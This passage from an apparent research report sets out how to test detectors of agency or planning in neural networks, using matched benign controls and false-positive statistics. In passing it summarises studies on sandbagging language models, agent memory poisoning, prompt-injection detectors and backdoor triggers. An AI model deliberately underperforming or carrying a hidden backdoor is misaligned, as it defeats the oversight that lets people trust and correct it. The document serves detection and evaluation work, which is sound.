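| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good when judged on parts of speech alone. The random tags showed how much the 1,000-unit probe could have memorized. They also changed how two layers of the language model compared. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

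The control is itself flawed because it differs from the real task in more than the property that Hewitt and Liang wanted to isolate. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, so a probe for real parts of speech has to consider context, but in the control task "love" always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for such a task is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where this kind of control led to the wrong conclusion. A probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the paper. Another experiment in the same paper had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the model's own representations can't help a probe predict random tags.

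The third precedent concerns saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier's answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, working back from the output layer. A second test trained a new classifier on shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests. The maps from two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers had random weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained network. Such maps may have looked convincing because the outline of a bird seems a sensible reason to answer "bird".

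Three years later, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passed depended on the images. It used images containing two objects and compared networks of the same architecture that were trained to name one object or the other. Guided Backprop passed because it highlighted whichever object determined the answer. These networks are close to the controls an agency detector needs, because they receive the same images and differ in which object they were trained to name. A network with random weights differs from a trained one in everything that training produces, so the random copy of Leela couldn't show whether Jenner and colleagues' probe was detecting a plan or a belief.

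### Networks compiled from a known program

To count a false alarm, a tester must be sure what the control network computes, and the surest way is to write the computation herself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the network's activations. It turns operations on single positions into feedforward layers, and operations that gather information from other positions into attention.

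One of their example programs computes what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". A small addition would turn it into a diagnostic program. Suppose the owner tries the key n times, and each attempt clicks with probability 0.8 if the battery is flat and 0.2 if the starter is faulty. If the two faults start out equally probable and a fraction f of the attempts click, the log odds of a flat battery are

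n (2f − 1) ln 4

If six attempts out of ten click, the odds are 16 to 1 that the battery is the cause, a probability of 0.94. The battery is the more probable cause whenever f, the fraction of attempts that click, is above one half, so the program only needs to compare f with one half to name the more probable part. The resulting network would be a benign control in which every weight has a known purpose.

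A compiled control would also look very little like a trained network. Most of its weights and activations would be zero, and a detector could read each variable from its own direction. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the activations to hide this layout. They also say the programming language can't express computation in which parts of a network raise or lower the probabilities of several outputs, though someone could perhaps extend it. They recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

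Making a compiled network more realistic can make its label less certain. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress a sorting network's activations into fewer dimensions, penalizing any departure from the original layer outputs. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. It appeared to have switched to a different way of encoding each number's target position, so the original program no longer described exactly what the network did.

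### Checking which algorithm is running

A network can give all the right answers by the wrong method, so the tester also needs to check its intermediate steps. An interchange intervention replaces some of the network's activations with those from a run on another input, as in the patching experiments on Leela. The tester first works out what the claimed algorithm would output after the same replacement, then compares that with the network's actual output.

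Suppose someone claims that a diagnostic network holds two pieces of evidence in separate places and adds them up. In this example, with invented numbers, clicking contributes ln 4 to the log odds of a flat battery, and silence contributes −ln 4. Dim headlights contribute ln 9, and bright ones −ln 9. A car that clicks and has dim headlights therefore gets odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. The tester runs the network on this car, but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the clicking evidence with those from a silent car with bright headlights.

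If the claim is right, the log odds become ln 9 − ln 4 and the output drops to 0.69. If she replaces the headlight evidence instead, the output drops to 0.31. We would not expect either number from a network that had memorized an answer for each combination of evidence. Replacing any activation outside the two places should leave the output at 0.97.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used interchange interventions to train networks as well as to check them. They assigned each step of a known program to a part of a transformer, then trained the transformer so that replacing a part changed the transformer's output in the same way that replacing the corresponding step changed the program's. An earlier version of this training never intervened on the parts with no assigned step, so those parts could help compute the output while the network still passed the check. The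 stricter version also penalizes the network if replacing one of those parts changes the output.

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which run Tracr programs. Gupta and colleagues kept training the 16 in the main evaluation until, on held-out data, the network and the program always agreed after the same replacement, and the output never changed after a replacement elsewhere. In the example they show, the weights were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained transformer than those of a Tracr network.

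The label still depends on how activations are replaced. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their average values, only the parts with assigned steps affected the answer. When they replaced them with zeros, other parts affected it too. They say this may mean that the known circuits are "not entirely true", though many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

Training of this kind may also affect a detector directly. Gupta and colleagues compared several methods for finding circuits and found that ACDC, which uses interventions, clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing. Earlier comparisons had not settled which was better. But Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, and the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because of the training to 100%. An agency detector that used gradients could fail on such networks for the same reason. If only the controls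 had been trained this way, the detector might appear to classify them correctly as benign when it had only failed to work on them.

### Solvers written out as layers

A tester can also write an inference algorithm as a network with one layer per update, which engineers call unrolling. For the clicking car, three layers that each make one gradient-ascent update raise the probability of a flat battery from 0.5 to 0.685, exactly as the loop did. Such a network can output probabilities, unlike one compiled by Tracr, and its label is certain as long as its weights stay fixed.

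The tester might then train the size of each step to get a better answer from three layers. The steps would still follow the gradient of the ELBO, so the benign label would still be correct. If she trained all the weights, a layer could learn to do something else, and she would need interchange interventions to check whether it had. A larger trained network that contains a solver, such as MesaNet, requires similar care before she can label the whole network benign.

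### Trained networks whose algorithm researchers recovered

The most realistic controls are networks that learned inference without anyone writing it into them. In Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the transformers learned to predict symbols from a hidden Markov model. This is a process with a hidden state that changes at random and emits symbols as it does so. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer has to keep a posterior over the hidden states and update it after each symbol:

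new belief = b T(x) / (sum of the entries of b T(x))

Here b lists the current probabilities of the hidden states, and T(x) is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another while emitting x.

One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences gives a fractal. Shai and colleagues looked for this fractal in the transformer's last layer, where each position has 64 activations. Using linear regression, they found a two-dimensional projection of these activations that closely reproduced it.

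A regression with 64 inputs might find a pattern that isn't there, so the study included controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the regression was fitted on 20% of the data and the other 80% was plotted. Shuffling the beliefs among the input sequences made the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. If the regression could create the pattern by itself, it would have done so again with the shuffled beliefs, so this control works much like Hewitt and Liang's random tags.

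Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the transformer tracked beliefs or only the next symbol. An observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but differ about later ones. The distances between beliefs in the transformer's activations matched those between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. They found this match only when they combined the activations of all layers, because the last layer alone no longer separated the beliefs.

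These results show that someone can read a posterior from the network, but not how the network computes it. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined the steps in a transformer with a single layer. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention collects information from all earlier positions at once. They found that attention instead adds a separate correction for each symbol:

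prior + Σ [ P(state | this symbol alone) − prior ]

If a car clicks on two separate attempts to start it, and each click alone would raise the probability of a flat battery from 0.5 to 0.8, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, which can't be a probability. The correct posterior is 0.94. In the transformer, the points after attention formed a fractal with a different shape from that of the true beliefs. The ordinary feed-forward network that comes next in the layer turned them into something close to the true beliefs.

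Piotrowski and colleagues also used the process's transition probabilities to predict how much attention each symbol should receive. For one version of Mess3, they predicted that attention would fall by 45% with each step further into the past, and the trained network's attention closely matched that prediction. Predicting the attention pattern and the vectors it moves is stronger evidence about the algorithm than a regression on the activations. A tester who wanted to use the network as a control could add interchange interventions to check that these parts produce the answer.

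Such a network is still a benign control, since it estimates hidden states and its predictions don't affect the process. But it doesn't perform the step-by-step updates of the textbook algorithm. A tester who assumed it did and paired it with an iterative planner would introduce the difference she was trying to remove. The networks are also tiny and the processes artificial. Piotrowski and colleagues expect the same tension between Bayes' rule and attention in large language models, but they studied it on Mess3.

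| Source of controls | Certainty of the label | Realism | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program (Tracr) | Highest, because the program determines the weights | Lowest | The detector exploits the tidy layout |
| Solver written out as layers | High while the updates keep their form | Low | Further training changes what a layer does |
| Training against a known program (InterpBench) | High for the inputs and interventions tested | Moderate | The training leaves traces such as small gradients |
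| Recovered algorithm (Shai and colleagues; Piotrowski and colleagues) | Lowest, because some computation may go unnoticed | Highest, though the networks are small | The network reaches the right answer in an unexpected way |

A tester could begin with compiled networks, where a false alarm is hard to dispute, and use the recovered ones only on detectors that pass. The planted optimizers need the same scrutiny. A network trained to reach a goal may have learned heuristics that happen to work instead of a search, so a detector that doesn't flag it hasn't necessarily missed one.

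### What has to match

Suppose a tester has 50 planners, all recurrent (they apply the same weights repeatedly), and 50 inference networks, all feed-forward. A detector that only checks for recurrence will classify all 100 correctly. If she adds 50 recurrent inference networks and 50 feed-forward planners, the detector will wrongly flag all the new inference networks and miss all the new planners. Its accuracy over the 200 networks will be 50%, no better than chance.

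Even a partial imbalance can mislead. If 80% of the planners and 20% of the inference networks were recurrent, the same detector would be right 80% of the time. Recurrence is easy to notice, but a classifier trained on activations could pick up any difference that separates the two groups in its examples. The table lists the most likely differences.

| Feature | How to match it | What the detector might otherwise respond to |
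|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Use the same kinds of layer and connection | Recurrence or attention |
| Size | Use the same number of layers and weights | Large networks |
| Iterations | Run the same number of updates, with the same stopping rule | Long computation |
| Candidates | Give both tasks the same number of possible answers | How far the network narrows the options |
| Shape of the score | Use the same range of scores and the same number of peaks | Confident answers |
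| Input distribution | Show both networks the same inputs, including those that only one of them needs | Particular words or numbers |
| Task accuracy | Compare each network with the best possible answer to its task | Competence |
| Ease of decoding | Train the same probes on both and compare their selectivity | Tidy storage of intermediate results |

The first four mostly require setting up the networks in the same way, but the others are harder. For example, the softmax controller that valued a flood at ln 1,000,000 almost always opened left, while the station's output was much less certain. A detector could separate the two by their confidence alone. Giving the reward the same strength as the evidence removes most of this difference.

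Raw success rates are a poor way to match accuracy, because even a perfect controller floods the field only 80% of the time. The tester can instead compute the ideal output for each task and measure the KL divergence between it and the network's output.

Ease of decoding is the hardest property to control, since nobody directly chooses how a trained network stores its intermediate results. If the planners' results are easier to decode, a detector based on probes will seem to detect planning. The tester can measure how well the same probe reads the same quantity, such as the message about a gate, in both networks. If a difference remains after she has matched everything else, she can check whether the detector's alarms correlate with ease of decoding.

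One objection to matching is that some of these features may be real signs of agency. Planners in ordinary use might iterate more than inference networks do, and a detector could reasonably use that difference. Matching removes this information, so a detector may do worse on matched controls than it would on ordinary networks. But a detector that relies on iteration would be useless for a system like LawZero's Predictor, which may iterate heavily because it is doing inference.

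### A design with 120 networks

The design proposed here extends the irrigation example to two identical rows of ten gates, with a field between each pair of adjacent gates. All numbers are illustrative. A field floods with probability 0.9 if both neighbouring gates open left, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. The gates in the first row are already set, but the networks can't see them. Each network's output sets the gates in the second row.

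Half of the networks are stations, which infer the settings of the first row from sensors in its fields. The other half are controllers, which set the second row according to preferences about whether each of its fields should flood. Every network receives the sensor readings, the preferences, and notices of whether the sensors are wired backwards and whether the motors run backwards. A station needs only the readings and the notice about the sensors, while a controller needs only the preferences and the notice about the motors.

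As with the single gate, the two tasks have the same arithmetic if the controller treats its reward as evidence. With just two gates, one field and a factor of (9, 1), the scores are

both left: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

one left: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.0

neither left: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8

Two settings have exactly one gate open left, so the scores add up to 20 and each gate opens left with probability 13.2/20, or 0.66. The station's answer drops to 0.34 if the sensors are wired backwards, and the controller's answer drops to 0.34 if the motors run backwards. Ten gates have 1,024 possible settings, few enough for the tester to compute the exact answers.

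She then writes three programs, one each for variational inference, message passing and MCMC, and makes each run ten updates. Message passing needs nine rounds to carry information from one end of the row to the other. In the MCMC program, each update is a sweep that proposes a change to every gate. The program takes its random numbers from an extra input so that the tester can repeat a run exactly. Ten sweeps may not bring the sampler to the exact answer, but any shortfall is the same for both members of a pair.

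The tester builds each program into two architectures, a recurrent network that applies the same block ten times and a transformer with ten separate layers. She can train both with strict interchange intervention training, but Gupta and colleagues used it only on transformers with simpler programs, so it may not work here. Since the outputs include probabilities, she also has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Gupta and colleagues counted a change of 0.05 or more as an effect for tasks with numerical outputs.

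Finally, she repeats the training from ten random starting points, or seeds. The total is

3 algorithms × 2 sources of the factor × 2 architectures × 10 seeds = 120 networks

These form 60 matched pairs, each with a station and a controller that share an algorithm, an architecture and a seed. If one member of a pair fails its interchange tests, she should discard both, because keeping the other would unbalance the groups. Whether ten seeds are enough depends on how precisely she needs to know the false-positive rate.

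If the detector requires training, each pair should go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. Otherwise the detector might recognize a network by its resemblance to its partner. For a harder test, she can train the detector on the 60 transformers and test it on the 60 recurrent networks, or train it on networks that run two of the algorithms and test it on the 40 that run the third. A detector that succeeds only on familiar architectures has probably learned how those architectures store information.

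She should also vary the order of the inputs from pair to pair, so that the detector can't just learn that controllers read the third input. If the detector would have a description of each input in real use, it should have one here too.

In this design, the controllers receive their preferences as input. An agent may instead have a fixed goal in its weights, and its benign partner should then have an equally fixed belief. For example, a controller that always prefers floods at ln 9 could be paired with a station that has learned that a flood in each field is nine times as likely as the gates alone would suggest. Both networks then have a constant (9, 1) in their weights, but only the controller's constant is a preference.

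### Removing one feature at a time

If a detector flags both members of most pairs, it is responding to something that stations and controllers share. To find out what that is, the tester can add simpler networks that work on the same row of gates.

| Network | Iterates | Scores candidates | Scores them by outcomes | Output moves the gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass station | No | No | No | Yes |
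| Shifter | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Pattern matcher | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disconnected planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Controller | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three benign controls are a single-pass station, a shifter and a pattern matcher. The single-pass station has learned to map readings directly to probabilities, with one hidden layer and no updates. The shifter receives a row of gate settings and moves them one place along at each of ten updates. It iterates for as long as the controller does, but never compares one candidate with another. The pattern matcher searches for the row of settings closest to a pattern in its input, and its score would be the same if there were no fields.

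The tester can then look for the first network in the table that the detector flags. A detector that passes the single-pass station but flags the shifter is responding to repeated updates. One that passes the shifter but flags the pattern matcher is probably responding to the scoring of candidates. One that first flags the disconnected planner may be responding to outcomes, but the tester should conclude this only if the detector also passes the stations, because they use evidence and a model of the fields and the pattern matcher has neither.

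The disconnected planner is a controller whose cable to the motors has been cut, and it receives no signal that this has happened. Its weights and activations are the same as the connected controller's, so an internal test will flag both or neither. Flagging the disconnected planner is correct if the test is meant to detect search over outcomes, but it is a false positive if the test is meant to detect a network that is steering the gates. The tester should therefore report it separately from the benign controls.

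A single network of each kind might trigger the detector by chance or because of a quirk of its task. The tester needs several seeds of each kind, trained in the same two architectures, and more than one task that iterates without scoring anything. If, for instance, the detector flags the shifter but not a network that repeatedly reverses the row, iteration alone can't explain the flag.

### Pairs with identical internals

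Matching can go so far that nothing inside the networks differs. Suppose the tester reduces the inputs to one list of factors, such as (9, 1), and one notice about whether to reverse the answer. The inputs don't indicate whether a factor comes from a sensor or a preference. The station and the controller then receive the same inputs and learn the same answers. If they also start from the same seed and train on the same examples in the same order, they end up with the same weights.

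As with the single gate, no internal test can separate such a pair, so the tester shouldn't count the failure against any particular detector or include these pairs among the 60. The networks in the main design come close to this situation, because a station and a controller may run the same computation on different inputs. An internal test that ignores what the inputs mean could then fail for the same reason.

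Identical pairs are still useful for checking the test procedure. If an internal detector gives the two networks different results, either the detector is random or it is getting the labels from something other than the weights, such as the weight file's name. Running the detector twice on the same network will show which.

Two copies of a network with identical weights are the strictest controls for tests that change what an output causes. The tester connects the inputs of one copy, the station, to sensors in the first row, and those of the other, the controller, to preferences about the second row. She then reverses the second row's motors and notifies only the controller, because the reversal bears only on the controller's task. The controller's answers flip and the station's stay the same, but this result depends entirely on how she wired the notice. Since the weights are identical, the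 agency belongs to the network together with its connections, so the tester has to label and test that whole system.

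## Measuring the false-positive rate and setting the alarm threshold

Two testers can run the same detector on the same benign controls and report very different false-positive rates, depending on what they count and how they group it. The examples below use the irrigation stations and their matched controllers. All the results for these networks are invented, but the formulas are standard.

### Counting networks, not inputs

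Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 inputs from each of 20 stations. She has 20,000 results but only 20 networks. If one station has a quirk that triggers the detector, most of its 1,000 results may be alarms, and she can learn little from them about the other stations. People use an agency detector to decide whether to trust a network, so each network should count once.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines a detector meant to catch AI agents that leak data after someone has planted malicious entries in their memory. The study of harmless use called for 4,160 sessions with 13 language models. The alarm in these sessions depended entirely on whether the agent looked something up in its memory before sending a message, and some models did this habitually. The sessions are therefore closer to 13 independent observations than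 to 4,160.

The tester also needs a rule for combining the results from many inputs into one verdict, and she should choose it before she sees those results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads). One detector, ProtectAI v2, wrongly flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in the AgentDojo benchmark. Because a task can involve several outputs, these errors would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Similarly, if a tester calls a network an agent when any of 100 inputs sets off the detector, and each input has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, she will flag 63% of benign networks.

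### How many controls are enough

If the true false-positive rate is p, the probability that none of n independent controls sets off the detector is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this, the tester would have seen at least one alarm more than 95% of the time.

| Controls, with no alarms | 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate |
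|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the test produces any alarms, the tester can report an exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate. If the true rate were at the lower end, she would see at least as many alarms as she observed only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, she would see that many or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

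Published audits of whole networks can be very small. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of analysts to find language models that deliberately underperformed on tests. In a trial game with simple models, the analysts accused none of the three benign models. In the final game, other researchers had made the benign models harder to judge, for example by training one to overuse double negatives, and the analysts at first accused all three. This suggests that benign models that are harder to judge cause more false alarms, but a false-positive rate of 50% in both games would produce each result one time in eight. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of analysts are too few for statistical guarantees.

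### Seeds of the same design

The limits in the table assume that the networks are independent, but networks that differ only in their random seed share an architecture, an algorithm and a training procedure. In the 120-network design, the 60 stations are six network designs with ten seeds each. If all ten seeds of each network design got the same verdict, the tester would have only six independent observations, and the upper limit after no alarms would be 39% instead of 4.9%.

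The truth is probably between these extremes. Statisticians estimate the effective number of observations by dividing the number of networks by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of seeds per design and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two seeds of the same design.

| ρ | Effective number of stations | Approximate upper limit after no alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% |
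| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

A tester who sees no alarms can't estimate ρ, because all the verdicts are the same. She should report the limits for effective sample sizes of both 60 and 6. The correlation matters much less if she only wants to know how the detector treats new seeds of these six designs. To make a claim about inference networks in general, she needs more designs. Sixty networks from 30 designs, with two seeds each, would give a limit of about 7% if ρ were 0.5.

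Even a large study covers only a small fraction of the possible cases. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a program run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The program tested detectors of trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input switches on. It produced 19,264 networks, about half of them with trojans. For one round of image classifiers, the settings the researchers could control allowed about 900 million different networks, of which they could analyse about 300.

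### Setting the threshold on separate networks

Most detectors produce a score, and the tester has to decide how high it must be to count as an alarm. One simple method is to score some benign networks and set the threshold just above the highest score among them. Even a bad detector will then raise no alarms on those networks.

The false-positive rate is how often new benign networks exceed the threshold. If the tester sets the threshold at the highest score among n benign networks, a new network of the same kind will exceed it with probability 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 networks is equally likely to have the highest score. That is 5% for 19 networks and 1% for 99. But these figures are averages over the many sets of networks she could have sampled. With 19 networks, the true false-positive rate will be above 10% about one time in seven, so she still has to measure it on benign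 networks she didn't use to set the threshold.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used this method to detect backdoors (trojans) in language models. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean networks used for nothing else, but at first measured the false-positive rate only on networks trained with one recipe. In a later test that varied the learning rate, the detector flagged two of six clean networks. After a correction for the size of each network's weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored network in that test. Varying the learning rate was the right check, though zero alarms in six networks still leaves an upper limit of 39% on the false-positive rate. For one architecture, the threshold came from a single clean network, and a second network of the same kind would exceed such a threshold half the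 time.

A tester therefore needs three separate sets of networks, for training the detector, setting its threshold and making the final count. Matched pairs should stay in the same set, and so should all seeds of a design. TrojAI used a similar division. One team's early detectors did very well on the training networks and poorly on those the organizers had withheld. The team's next version did worse on the training networks but better on the withheld ones.

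Repeated testing can also make a final test set unreliable. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a detector on the same 60 controls, and each version has a true false-positive rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one version raises no alarms, and the developer may then report a false-positive rate of zero for that version. TrojAI's teams could submit new detectors about every 12 hours, so the organizers kept another set of networks to check whether the teams were tuning their detectors to the test. They found no sign of this in the cases they examined.

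The analyst should not know which networks are benign, because that knowledge could influence her if she has to decide whether to repeat a failed run or how to interpret a borderline result. Reese and colleagues had teams submit their detectors as software, which the organizers ran on networks the teams never received, so people could not solve cases by hand. For an agency detector, someone other than the analyst should give the networks random names, remove training records from their files and keep the labels secret until the verdicts are final.

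### Spectrum bias

Suppose the tester runs a detector on the 60 stations and on 180 plain image classifiers.

| Benign controls | Alarms | Networks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations that use variational inference | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Stations that use message passing | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Stations that use MCMC | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Plain classifiers | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| All stations | 10 | 60 | 16.7% |
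| All controls | 10 | 240 | 4.2% |

She could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 4.2%. She could lower it to 1% without changing the detector by adding 760 more classifiers that raise no alarms. But someone testing a network that runs MCMC needs to know about the 40% rate.

The exact 95% interval for that figure runs from 19% to 64%, and it would be wider if the ten seeds of each design tended to get the same verdict. The difference between variational inference and MCMC is probably real. If the two groups had the same rate and their networks were independent, all eight alarms would fall on the MCMC stations only about one time in 600. The two alarms on message passing are too few to show that it differs from variational inference.

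In medicine, this error is called spectrum bias. A test may look accurate when tried on obviously ill patients and healthy volunteers, then do much worse on people whose symptoms have another cause. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein first reported the problem in 1978, and researchers have since been advised to report how accuracy varies between subgroups. The variation can be large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms than in the comparison studies.

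Some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect", since a rate measured on one group can be correct for that group even if it doesn't hold for another. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that a test developed on high-risk patients typically misses more cases and raises fewer false alarms when doctors use it on people at lower risk.

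Detectors for AI systems show the same effect. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of harmless tool outputs in a second benchmark. The researchers first measured the memory-poisoning detector's false positives on sessions where an attack had failed. Only the later study of ordinary sessions showed that the detector was responding to memory lookups.

Controls can also be too hard, which makes a test look worse than it is. *Diagnostic and Prognostic Value of Chest Radiographs for COVID-19 at Presentation* used a control group of unusually sick patients, whose death rate was almost four times that of the COVID-19 patients. The paper acknowledges that this probably made the X-rays look worse at ruling out the disease than they were. Matched stations are also unusually hard controls, so their 16.7% false-positive rate may be too high for ordinary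 networks.

The choice of controls doesn't always matter. When *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* excluded studies whose controls included people not suspected of having the disease, the estimated accuracy hardly changed. Testers can check this by reporting the false-positive rate separately for each control group, which also lets readers choose the rate that best fits their own networks.

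### What an alarm is worth

The probability that a flagged network is an agent depends on how common agents are as well as on the detector. Suppose 1 network in 100 is an agent, meaning that it searches over outcomes, and the detector catches 90% of agents. Among 10,000 networks, it will catch 90 of the 100 agents and raise false alarms on some of the other 9,900.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
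|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (all controls) | 413 | 18% |
| 16.7% (stations) | 1,650 | 5% |
| 40% (MCMC stations) | 3,960 | 2% |

These shares apply only if the 10,000 networks resemble the controls used to measure each rate. The 18%, for example, comes from assuming that three quarters of the benign networks are plain classifiers.

Another way to express the value of an alarm is

odds of agency after an alarm = odds before × (catch rate / false-positive rate)

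For the stations, an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.167, or 5.4. For MCMC stations, it multiplies them by only 2.25.

Validation studies usually include a much larger share of positives than a user would encounter. About half of TrojAI's networks, for example, had trojans. If half the networks in a study of agency detectors were agents, 69% of alarms would be correct even at a false-positive rate of 40%. A study that reports the share of alarms that were correct should therefore also report how many of its networks were positives.

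Nobody knows how common agents are among networks trained to predict. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method would very rarely produce a dangerous Predictor. If 1 in 10,000 were dangerous, and the detector caught 90% of these and had the stations' false-positive rate, only about 1 alarm in 1,850 would be correct. But dismissing an alarm because dangerous Predictors should be rare would be circular, since the detector is meant to help check whether their argument holds for a particular Predictor. It would be better to test the network further.

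### Comparing matched pairs

The rates above cover stations and controllers separately. Each station has a matched controller, so the tester can also compare the verdicts within each pair. Suppose the detector flags 54 of the 60 controllers and 10 of the 60 stations, as follows.

| | Station flagged | Station not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Controller flagged | 9 pairs | 45 pairs |
| Controller not flagged | 1 pair | 5 pairs |

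The detector gives both networks the same verdict in 14 pairs, so these pairs don't show whether it can tell them apart. In the other 46, it flags only one network. If it were responding only to features that the two networks share, plus random noise, it would flag the station about as often as the controller in these 46 pairs. The split of 45 to 1 rules that out. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

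Suppose another detector flags 54 controllers and 50 stations. In six pairs it flags only the controller, and in two only the station. Chance alone would give a split at least this uneven 29% of the time. This detector catches as many controllers as the other one, but there is little evidence that it responds to what distinguishes them from stations. Pairs generated from different seeds of the same design can also be less independent, so the tester should check whether the result holds in each design.

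If the detector flags both networks in a pair, their scores may still be useful, because the controller may have the higher one. The tester can see this from an ROC curve, which plots the share of planted optimizers flagged against the share of controls flagged as the threshold changes. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen planted optimizer scores higher than a randomly chosen control. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that scores networks at random.

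This area also depends on the choice of controls. Suppose a detector always scores controllers above plain classifiers but can't distinguish them from stations at all. On the 180 classifiers and 60 stations together, the area would be

(180 × 1 + 60 × 0.5) / 240 = 0.875

This would pass the 0.85 standard that TrojAI's analysts used to select good detectors for one of their studies. On the stations alone, the area under the curve would be 0.5. The tester should therefore draw a separate curve for each inference algorithm, using only matched controls.

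The area under the ROC curve is an average over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so it can't replace the two error rates at the chosen threshold. Sixty controls are also too few to tell us much about very low false-positive rates. Each control is 1.7% of the total, so the curve has no point between 0% and 1.7%.

### Reducing false alarms without missing agents

A developer could stop the false alarms on MCMC by making the detector ignore every signal that the MCMC stations produce. But some agents plan by inference, and the detector may need those signals to catch them. Suppose there are 20 controllers for each of three algorithms, and the detector first catches 18 in each group. If the change makes it miss all the MCMC controllers, it will still catch 36 of the 60, and someone who looked only at this total might not notice that it no longer detects one kind of planning.

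If the internals of the stations and controllers differ, an internal detector may avoid the false alarms and still catch the controllers, but the developer has to check. After every change to the detector or its threshold, she should recount the alarms on both the benign controls and the planted optimizers, separately for each algorithm. She should do the final count on new networks.

The table compares three ways to reduce false alarms. The stations and controllers columns give the number of networks that get an alarm, an undetermined verdict and a pass, in that order. For the last column, we again assume that 1 network in 100 is an agent.

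| Method | 60 stations | 60 controllers | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 10 / 0 / 50 | 54 / 0 / 6 | 5% |
| Stricter threshold | 2 / 0 / 58 | 30 / 0 / 30 | 13% |
| Second test after an alarm | 1 / 0 / 59 | 43 / 0 / 17 | 30% |
| Undetermined between the two thresholds | 2 / 8 / 50 | 30 / 24 / 6 | 13% |

The stricter threshold requires the fewest resources, but here it lets half the controllers through undetected. Among 10,000 networks, it would avoid 1,320 false alarms and miss 40 more agents, or one agent for every 33 false alarms avoided. It is therefore better only if missing an agent is less than 33 times as bad as a false alarm. For a network that will monitor other AI systems, a missed agent could easily be more than 33 times as bad.

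A second test works best if it makes different errors from the first. An output-effect test is a good candidate to run after an internal detector raises an alarm, because it doesn't look for signs of search. In the table, it clears nine of the ten stations that the first detector flagged, but it also clears 11 controllers. It can't recover the six controllers that the first detector missed, because it runs only after an alarm.

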